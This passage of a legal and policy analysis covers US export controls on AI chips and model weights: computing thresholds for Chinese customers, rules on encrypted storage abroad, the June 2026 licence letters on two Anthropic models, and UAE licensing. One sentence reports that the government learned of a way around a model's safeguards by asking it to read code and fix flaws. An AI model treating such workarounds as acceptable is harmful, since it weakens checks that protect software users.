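12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the limit with its 758th H100, which is about 95 servers with eight chips each. In the 50-megawatt example, the operator has 30,000 H200s and would reach the limit by renting about 2.5 per cent of them to Chinese companies.

With newer chips it takes far fewer. Nvidia's data sheet for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That speed assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the rate by skipping some of the arithmetic. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is 360,000 trillion for the rack, or 5,000 trillion per chip. Each chip therefore has a TPP of 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. Each chip in the successor, the GB300, is no faster at 8 bits but reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. Since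 the highest value counts, its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | about 95 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 301 | just over four racks |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 | just under three racks |

TPP is a rate of computation, so the threshold does not depend on how long a company rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not.

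An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three linked sites provides 14.2 million TPP in total and exceeds the threshold, but it would not if the sites were independent. Cloud companies connect their sites so that they can move work between them, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

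It is less clear whether an operator must add its customers' computing power together. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but not separately. A cautious operator will count them together. It should also find out who is buying through resellers, because the rule covers indirect access. A developer that sells its model's answers rather than chip time may have to add up its customers' use too, because the phrase "to or for" is broad enough that answering a Chinese company's questions could count as using computing power on its behalf.

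Section 744.24 continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre with no Chinese customers later takes on enough of them to exceed the threshold, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A re-exporter also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of US parts, so covered US-origin chips remain subject to the control even when they are built into a foreign server.

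BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day, so an operator relying on this exception has to know what its customer is doing with them. This is much harder to check than the number of chips it rents out.

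The following cases show how the tests combine. They assume that nobody is on the Entity List and that no waiver applies.

| Buyer and site | Chips rented to Chinese companies | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company in Norway | none | No | No test applies |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | none | No, if the exporter reports | Exclusion for US-headquartered companies |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | none | Yes | Destination |
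| US cloud company in Saudi Arabia | none | Yes | Destination |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway | none | Yes | Ultimate parent |
| Norwegian operator in Norway | 700 H100s | No | Below 12,000,000 TPP |
| Norwegian operator in Norway | 800 H100s | Yes | Section 744.24 |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | 800 H100s | Yes | Section 744.24, which the exclusion does not cover |

### What remains of the cloud opinions

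Until November, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. In its 2009 and 2014 opinions, BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the customer. Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in places where sending the chips would have required a licence.

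BIS left in place the opinions that cloud computing is not an export, and instead regulated the chips that provide it. For example, Nvidia needs a licence to ship chips to an operator if it knows the operator will serve large Chinese customers. If the operator starts serving such customers only after it has received them, it changes the chips' end use. That change counts as a transfer, which BIS can regulate even though the chips stay where they are.

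Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. Without a licence, an operator can still rent any number of lawfully acquired chips to companies that have no parent in D:5 or Macau, and up to 12,000,000 TPP to those that do. Data centres in the United States also appear to fall outside section 744.24, because using a chip there involves neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. If so, a Chinese company could rent a cluster in Virginia without a licence, while renting the same cluster in Norway would require one. The US government can, however, monitor and interrupt such a customer's use more easily in the United States.

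BIS said it wanted to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipment, but they still differ. In January 2026, BIS decided to review exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as the H200, case by case if the applicant meets certain conditions. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. Applications for remote access under section 744.24 get case-by-case review regardless of the chip's TPP, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of renting GB200s abroad than of importing them.

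### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

Operators that exceeded the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus threatening their supply of new chips, which is serious for a data centre that must replace its hardware every few years to stay competitive. This threat may also be easier to defend in court than a fine, because an operator that merely continues an existing service ships nothing and makes no new use of its chips, so it is hard to say which regulated act would need the licence.

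The rule also makes claims about whether such deployments were legal under the old rules. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which BIS had not withdrawn, and point out that BIS calls section 744.24 a new control. If the old rules had already covered cloud customers, there would have been little need for a new one.

BIS can argue that chips for companies with Chinese parents have needed a licence everywhere since November 2023. The scope of this requirement depends largely on whether it covers only chips exported "to" these companies or also chips bought "for" them. BIS's May 2026 guidance describes a requirement for exports "to" such companies, which suggests that they have to receive the chips. The preamble of the November rule instead describes existing controls on chips "for" such companies. That could include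 a cluster that a Malaysian operator bought to fulfil a contract with a single Chinese tenant, even if the tenant never took possession.

The operators seem to have the better argument if they ran a general cloud service with some Chinese customers among many. Their position is weaker if a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and used them all, with a local firm as the nominal owner. An investigator could then reasonably ask whether the local firm was the real recipient. Some operators may also have broken the older end-use rules if they knew a customer was working on weapons.

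General Prohibition 10 normally forbids an operator to knowingly use or service hardware that arrived without a necessary licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, however, BIS said in May 2026 that its new guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing such items "until further notice". Operators can therefore keep their machines running, but this gives them no right to serve Chinese customers after the February deadline. BIS can also withdraw the permission at any time, so such a site is a poor choice for a developer that needs capacity for years.

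### Objections to the threshold

Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in their comments. An operator might complain that the limit is too low. Three racks of GB300s are a small part of any AI data centre, and a foreign carmaker or bank with a Chinese parent could need that much for ordinary business. BIS set the limit in TPP, so fewer chips will fit under it with each new generation.

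That second complaint is weak. BIS wants to limit computing power, and 200 GB300s provide about as much as 758 H100s when measured by TPP. However, the GB300's TPP is high because the chip is fast at 4-bit calculations. Developers use 4-bit numbers mostly to run models, while much training still needs more precise numbers, so TPP overstates the GB300's advantage for training.

There is a stronger case that the limit is too high for its purpose. BIS says it wants to prevent access at a level that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training V3, its open-weight model of December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. At that rate, 757 chips would take:

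2,788,000 ÷ (757 × 24) = 153 days

A company could thus stay within the threshold and, in five months, train a model that was among the best of its kind two years ago. It could also run 58 copies of the trillion-parameter model from the opening example, using 13 H100s for each. If it rented from several unconnected operators, each operator could stay under the threshold.

The leading models of 2026 take far more computing power to train than V3 did, and training one model across sites that share no fast network is difficult. The threshold will probably slow a Chinese company that wants to compete at the frontier, but it does much less to stop one from running a good model that already exists. A lower threshold would cover more of this use, but it would also require many more ordinary businesses to apply for licences.

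### Objections to the five countries

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five countries. BIS also did not show how much diversion new licences would prevent beyond what better enforcement of existing rules would. Several of the five have a large electronics trade, but that does not prove that they tolerate smuggling.

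For Singapore, there is at least a public case. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China. The rule does not mention Megaspeed, and the investigation does not concern Brazil. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, but a Brazilian operator cannot respond to evidence it has not seen.

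Smugglers can also move their route to a neighbouring country that is not on the list. BIS can respond by adding that country, but only after someone has noticed the new route.

Gayed, who welcomes the rule, reads its exclusion for US-headquartered companies as openly favouring them over foreign competitors. If an American and a Malaysian cloud company build next to each other in Johor, only the Malaysian one will have to wait for a licence. One security argument for the difference is that US authorities can more easily inspect an American company's records and prosecute its managers. But the same argument would apply to a Japanese or Norwegian company with a good record, and the exclusion does not cover either.

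Critics also object to how the government made the rule. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue it without prior notice and comment. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule is still binding, but it may be harder to interpret because operators with questions about linked data centres or shared customers must ask an agency that did not draft the text, with the February deadline approaching.

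## When storing or running model weights abroad counts as an export

A developer that copies its model's weights to a data centre abroad is exporting them, even if it owns the data centre. It usually needs no licence, because in November 2026 BIS removed the only classification that named model weights. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models by letter and gave their developer 90 minutes to comply.

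### How BIS classifies weights

BIS created classification 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The law firm King & Spalding explains that it did not cover open-weight models or closed models below that threshold.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (roughly, a word fragment) of training text. The trillion-parameter model in the opening example would therefore have reached the threshold after:

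10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

That is about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they would need far more text to reach the threshold. Two files of the same size could therefore fall on opposite sides of it, and BIS would have needed the developer's training records to tell them apart.

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that companies produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the example's 30,000 H200s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 97 days, so a Norwegian company could have made a controlled item in Norway with no American help beyond the chips. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS also told US cloud companies to look for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of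 a foreign company and then handed over the weights.

The exclusion of open-weight models fits a general rule that published information is outside the EAR. It also reflects the practical limit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

The November rule removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster, so unpublished weights are now classified under general rules that do not mention them. Under BIS's rules on scope, an item that is subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List is "EAR99", so unpublished weights should normally be EAR99. A company can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but not to heavily sanctioned countries, parties on the Entity List or buyers with certain weapons-related uses.

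Some weights may fall under another entry on the list. For example, a model that a chip maker trained on its confidential manufacturing data might contain controlled technology for making chips.

Weights may also fall outside the EAR entirely. The EAR define "technology" as information for developing, producing or using an item, and "software" as programs. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they fit neither definition neatly, and information that is not "technology" is outside the EAR. Either way, the developer needs no licence for a site in Norway or India, but the question matters if the government later tries to require one.

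The table shows how the rules apply to four things a developer might do, and what would change if BIS required a licence for the developer's model.

| Act | Does it count as an export, re-export or transfer? | Licence for EAR99 weights | If BIS required a licence for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending weights to the developer's own site abroad | Yes | Usually none | Licence needed |
| Storing an encrypted copy abroad | No, if it meets four conditions | None | None until someone decrypts it |
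| Letting foreign staff handle the weights | Yes, if weights are "technology" or source code | Usually none | Licence needed, with exemptions for some employees |
| Answering foreign users' questions | No, according to BIS's past opinions | None | Disputed since June 2026 |

### Sending weights to a foreign site

The EAR make no general exception for transfers within a company, so a US developer that copies model weights to its own servers in Norway is exporting them. The rules apply again if the developer later copies the weights from Norway to Malaysia or gives them to another company in Norway. Puerto Rico and other US territories count as domestic.

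Each upload is a separate export, so a developer that updates its model every month must comply with the rules in force on the day it sends each version. A licence requirement that takes effect in March does not make February's upload illegal, but it can block the next one.

### Storing an encrypted copy

Under the encrypted-storage provision, section 734.18(a)(5), "sending, taking, or storing" technology or software is not an export if several conditions are met. A commercial model easily meets the first, that the data be unclassified, but the others need more care.

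The weights must stay encrypted from the sender's "in-country security boundary" to the recipient's. Each boundary must lie within one country, so a developer cannot treat its offices in Virginia and Oslo as a single secure zone and send the file between them unencrypted. The sender and recipient may be the same company, so the provision works for backups. But the copy does not qualify if the storage company holds a usable key.

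The encryption must comply with the US standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, and the developer must manage its keys in line with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A strong cipher would not be enough if the keys were poorly protected. The developer may instead use other methods that are at least as effective.

Finally, the developer must not intentionally store the file in a D:5 country. Data passing through such a country over the internet does not count as stored there. The word "intentionally" should protect a developer whose storage company moves a copy to China without telling the developer, but not one that knew the service kept copies there.

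These are the conditions as of 17 August 2026. The November rule also amended part 734 of the EAR, which contains the provision, so a developer should check the latest wording before relying on it.

The provision can't cover a running model, because a server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

It is safer to assume that a model running abroad is an export, even if only the developer's American staff hold the decryption key. The EAR define a release as a disclosure to a foreign person, so the developer could argue that decryption releases nothing. The argument is stronger if the hardware also keeps the weights encrypted in memory. But the encryption provision covers data only while it is secured, and a separate rule requires authorisation for using a key to release technology even "to yourself".

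While weights remain EAR99, a developer can usually send them abroad unencrypted without breaking the EAR. But if BIS later required a licence, a backup that met the four conditions could stay where it is.

### Letting foreign staff handle the weights

The EAR do not treat access to properly encrypted data as a release, so a technician who replaces a failed drive of encrypted weights has not received an export. An export may well have occurred, however, if an engineer can open or copy the decrypted file.

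The rules on releases to foreign staff cover "technology" and source code but exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A developer could argue that weights are closer to object code because only computers can read them. If that argument is right, showing weights to an Indian engineer in California would not be an export, but sending the file to India still would be.

Whether storing or running EAR99 weights abroad counts as an export seldom affects who can work at a site. If BIS did require a licence, a foreign site that had permission to hold the weights could still share them with some employees from third countries. An employee who is a national only of countries in Country Group A:5 qualifies if the site releases the weights to them in one of those countries or in the United States. Someone with a second nationality outside the group does not qualify on this ground.

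Other employees can qualify if the host government has approved a security clearance for them, or if the company has them sign a non-disclosure agreement and screens them for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries. These contacts include regular travel to those countries and having business relationships, a home or a salary there. The company must keep its screening records for at least five years or for as long as it employs the person, whichever is longer.

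These exemptions apply only to permanent and regular employees. A contractor can count as one only if they work full-time and exclusively for the company, under its direction. A data-centre technician who looks after several customers' machines would therefore not qualify, and the developer would have to keep the technician away from decrypted weights or get permission for the release.

### Serving foreign users

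BIS has long held that running software remotely is not an export. That view seems to cover chatbot users, who receive only the model's answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on and that were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

The same reasoning should apply when the server is abroad. The developer exports the weights when it sends them to Norway, but a user in Sweden who queries the model there does not receive the weights. The November limit on providing computing power to Chinese companies is a separate rule about the chips.

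A model's answer can contain controlled technology. If a chip maker's model gave a foreign user unpublished manufacturing instructions that require a licence, that would count as an export even if the weights stayed on the server.

### Military and classified models

The State and Energy Departments, rather than BIS, control the export of some models. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence articles and related technical data, while the Energy Department controls technology for special nuclear materials. A commercial model does not normally become a defence article just because an army uses it. But a version that a contractor has trained on missile designs may contain ITAR technical data, and sending it to an ordinary commercial site could require the State Department's permission.

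ITAR's own encrypted-storage provision bars storage in Russia and in the countries on ITAR's list of prohibited destinations, according to JD Supra's *ITAR Defense Controls Catches Up*. Under the text in FindLaw's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the recipient must also be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with authorisation. A US contractor could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Norway for its own use, but could not send it to a Norwegian subsidiary that lacked authorisation.

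Neither provision covers classified data, however well the developer encrypts it. The US government must approve the site that hosts a classified model and everyone who has access to it, which in practice rules out an ordinary foreign data centre.

### The June 2026 letters

In June 2026, the US government used export controls for the first time to stop foreigners from using a leading AI model. The case involved two models from the US developer Anthropic. Anthropic had given Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations. Fable 5, its public model, was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

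On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before their release. The order said it created no mandatory licensing. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable before releasing it to the public.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, or providing it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company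 replied that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a workaround.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick wrote that negotiations had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

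On 30 June, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, including for releases to foreign staff, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, says Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

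The controls had lasted 18 days. During that time, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers to consider whether they need similar checks. A developer that could identify its foreign users might be able to keep serving Americans under such a letter, but it would still lose the rest of its market.

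### The legal arguments over the letter

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

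One objection is that a model may not be "technology", which is legally defined as information necessary for developing, producing or using some item. The letter did not name an item. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier. The department was worried about Mythos's ability to write working attacks, so it might have done better to cite an existing control on technology for developing "intrusion software".

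Even if a model is technology, a customer who receives only its answers has not obviously received the model. The letter treated network access as a release, contrary to the three BIS opinions. Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access, as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That is weaker evidence, because Congress sometimes confirms powers that an agency already has. BIS's November rule is better evidence for the critics, because it left the old opinions in place, which would have been an odd choice if access were already an export.

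The department could reply that the 2018 act gives it more power than it has used in the EAR. BIS states in its rules that they define only how far it has exercised its statutory authority, not the limits of that authority. This reply may help with the first legal ground, but it does little for the second, which comes from the EAR and applies only to items subject to them.

The letter's scope is also hard to justify under section 744.22. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for applying the section to every foreign person in the world. One argument for the broad scope is that a Chinese or Russian agency could open an account through a company in a friendly country. That risk would justify strict customer checks, but it much less clearly justifies barring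 a Canadian employee in San Francisco.

One customer, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, partly arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The department lifted the controls within a week of reports of the suit, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Anthropic did not go to court, and HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may bring faster results than a lawsuit. But negotiation also lets the department send a similar letter to someone else without a court having ruled on the first.

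Developers may also object that a licence requirement restricts free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The critics seem to have the better case on network access. Their arguments are less useful to a developer that keeps weights abroad, because sending the file is plainly a transmission out of the country. If the department wrote a letter that covered only copies of the weights, the developer would have to argue mainly that weights are neither technology nor software.

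### If a letter arrives when the weights are abroad

If the developer in the opening example received a letter like Anthropic's while running its model on 50 megawatts in Norway, it could no longer send updates there without a licence. Copies that had arrived lawfully would not become illegal exports just by staying on the site, but using them would be difficult. If the servers needed a new decryption key from the United States after each restart, sending the key could require a licence. Norwegian staff could not receive further access to the decrypted weights. Under the department's theory, answering foreign customers would also require a licence.

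Foreign customers would not have kept access if the model had been hosted in the United States, since the June letter also covered people abroad who used American servers. Hosting it in Norway adds risk because of the local staff and the operator. The exemption of 26 June covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it would have covered a Norwegian operator only if that operator was one of the trusted partners.

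An 18-day shutdown of the developer's 50 megawatts would cost it about $24 million in chips, buildings and other expenses, excluding lost sales, based on the yearly cost calculated earlier for 100 megawatts. The developer could avoid much of this cost by running another model at the site. The June letter named only two models, so a developer in that position could have run an older one. Published open-weight models are an even safer fallback because they are outside the EAR.

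HSF Kramer expects BIS to keep using such company-specific letters and says they make the rules more volatile. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could set technical thresholds and place the models that meet them in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has not yet given a final classification. Published thresholds would give developers more warning than letters do, because they could check a new model before sending it abroad.

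Foreign customers have less protection than the developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access in June without warning or any contractual remedy, and recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access. A customer can also ask for a refund clause or a substitute model, but no contract can oblige the developer to keep providing a model after the Commerce Department has told it to stop.

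## Licences, waivers and the terms attached to them

A company that needs permission to put chips in a foreign data centre can apply to BIS for a licence or look for a waiver, meaning any arrangement that removes the need for a separate licence. Licences are slow, but BIS can attach conditions to them. A waiver avoids the wait but may also remove the conditions. In November 2025 G42, the Emirati company building Stargate UAE, needed a licence with strict security terms to buy 35,000 chips. Since July 2026 it has been able to buy any number without a licence, under an approval that expires on 6 April 2027.

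### The routes to permission

To apply for a single licence, an exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application and object to it. BIS may approve it with conditions, such as requirements to guard the site or report its customers. A licence normally lasts four years, and BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to settle an application, but the time BIS spends waiting for more information doesn't count.

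An exporter that relies on a licence exception decides for itself whether it qualifies, and breaks the law if it is wrong. The Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception covers many sensitive goods going to close partners. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that parties using STA must meet detailed conditions on certification, notification and record-keeping. Exceptions now offer data-centre operators little help with AI chips. The November rule removed several exceptions that BIS had created in the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. It kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which is meant for chipmakers.

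BIS can also approve the buyer in advance. It does this for data centres through validated-end-user (VEU) status, and for companies in the UAE through a list of names in the EAR. It can instead move a whole country to a more favourable group, which changes the rules for many other products as well.

| Route | Who decides | What it covers | How a company loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single licence | BIS, with State, Defense and Energy | The items, parties and uses in the application | It expires, or BIS suspends or revokes it |
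| Licence exception | The exporter, under BIS's conditions | Any transaction that meets the conditions | The facts change, or BIS rewrites the exception |
| VEU status | A committee of US agencies | Eligible items for a specified data centre | The committee withdraws it |
| UAE approved list | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting two other officials | Chips for a named company in the UAE, in any number | The approval expires, or BIS amends the list |
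| Country group | BIS | The whole country, apart from any exclusions | BIS moves the country back |

### Validated end users

The Bureau of Industry and Security started the Validated End User programme in 2007 for trusted companies in China. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended the programme to data centres in September 2024. An approved data centre can receive its chips under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences. The operator does most of the work before approval, by showing that it meets what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* calls the programme's "stringent requirements".

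Applicants under the 2024 rule had to describe their physical security, networks, suppliers, and current and expected customers. They also had to accept visits by US officials and, once approved, report to BIS twice a year. The host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. An operator that met all its own requirements could therefore still fail to qualify if its government would not give that assurance.

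The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the programme in two and added geographic caps. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could apply for "universal" status, a single approval for sites in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other country. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Other companies could apply for "national" status, which let them install up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

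The caps would have blocked much of what the US government later promised the UAE. The 2025 deal provided for 400,000 chips a year for US companies in the UAE. Under the 7 per cent cap, those companies would have needed about 5.7 million comparable chips worldwide to place one year's allotment there. The national cap equals about 84,000 GB300s, fewer than the 100,000 chips a year the deal provided for G42.

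The January rule also tightened security requirements, modelling them on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services. The baseline security obligations were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025), but BIS announced before then that it would not enforce the rule.

The November 2026 rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and what BIS called its "other regulatory changes", which should include the caps and the split into universal and national status. The 2024 programme came from a separate rule and probably survives in its original form. But BIS amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the programme, so an applicant should check the current text of section 748.15 first.

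If the programme survives, it may now be more useful. According to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS opened it to any destination for which advanced AI chips need an export licence, except those in Country Group D:5. The eligible destinations did not include Malaysia or Brazil in 2024. Since November they should include both, so a Malaysian operator that can't use the exclusion for US companies could apply.

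### The UAE and Saudi approvals of 2025

In May 2025 the US and Emirati governments agreed a framework for technology cooperation. It included a 1-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department had just announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, but older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

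Those licences came slowly. According to Just Security, the department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and network equipment. Members of Congress raised the UAE's wider relationship with China.

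The November 2025 approvals probably allowed G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, 35,000 Blackwell chips each, though some accounts leave it unclear whether that figure covers each company or both together. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 chips draw about 68 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. Just Security describes the approvals as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, which fits 68 megawatts better than the 34 megawatts that half as many chips would draw.

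Both companies had hoped for far more. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years. Humain received at least some of its chips that December, but only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026. In the earlier example, a finished 100-megawatt building without chips costs about $15 million a month, so the six months between the framework and the approvals could have cost its owner about $90 million.

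The Commerce Department never published the security and reporting terms of these licences. G42 set up a compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, to meet such terms. Morgan Lewis, without naming G42, says that "certain UAE companies" have built frameworks to satisfy US demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and expects the US government to measure other companies in the region against them. That would make G42's system an unofficial standard, but one that is hard for competitors to follow because they can't read the conditions G42 designed it to meet.

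### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 to A:5, which includes the closest US partners. Saudi Arabia stayed in D:4. The UAE's new status made licence exceptions available for many products, including drones and equipment for oil fields and nuclear power stations.

BIS extended little of the benefit of the UAE's change of country group to AI chips. The change "does not by itself free up AI chip exports", according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), chips can go to the UAE without a licence only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and every end user are on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. Purchasers and intermediaries need not be on it.

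The list has three parts:

| Approved recipients | AI chips without a licence | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |

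A US cloud company can use the STA exception to equip a site with security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras, while G42 needs another authorisation. BIS also extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries but named the Emirati companies individually, so another G42 affiliate may not be covered.

Anthropic was not on the July list. An unlisted developer can ask BIS to add it, or can rent chips from a listed company, which probably does not make the developer an end user. The developer in the opening example could rent its 50 megawatts from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi without applying for anything, though it would still be exporting its model weights.

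To join the list, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company and start adding it to the list. This process is much faster than licensing was in 2025, partly because the Departments of Defense and Energy have no formal role in the decision. BIS says it will consider the applicant's ability to comply and its compliance record, but it has set no minimum security standard. A listing covers the company, whereas VEU status covers a specified data centre.

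MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. As Morgan Lewis notes, that statement appears only in the rule's introduction, so MGX's suppliers still need a licence.

BIS estimated that the July rule would spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, saving them 25 hours of paperwork and $950. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in forms. It leaves out the main benefit to a data-centre owner, which is not having to wait for a licence decision.

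### What happens on 6 April 2027

The approval for G42 and Core42 ends 270 days after the July rule took effect. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said the two must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply for a new approval, but it did not define the phrase.

Incorporating in Delaware would be the easiest way to meet the requirement, but it would change little if the owners and managers stayed in Abu Dhabi. In other parts of the chip rules, BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and a Delaware subsidiary of an Emirati parent would fail that test. Emirati officials have reportedly gone further and promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". But majority U.S. ownership would not guarantee U.S. control, since a minority owner can hold special voting rights or appoint the board.

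The binding text has a second problem. The approval "shall automatically expire" on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the text does not mention becoming a US company. So if G42 moved its headquarters to Texas in March, it would still need BIS to act. US companies have no general exemption in the UAE like the one they have in Malaysia, and must be on the list too.

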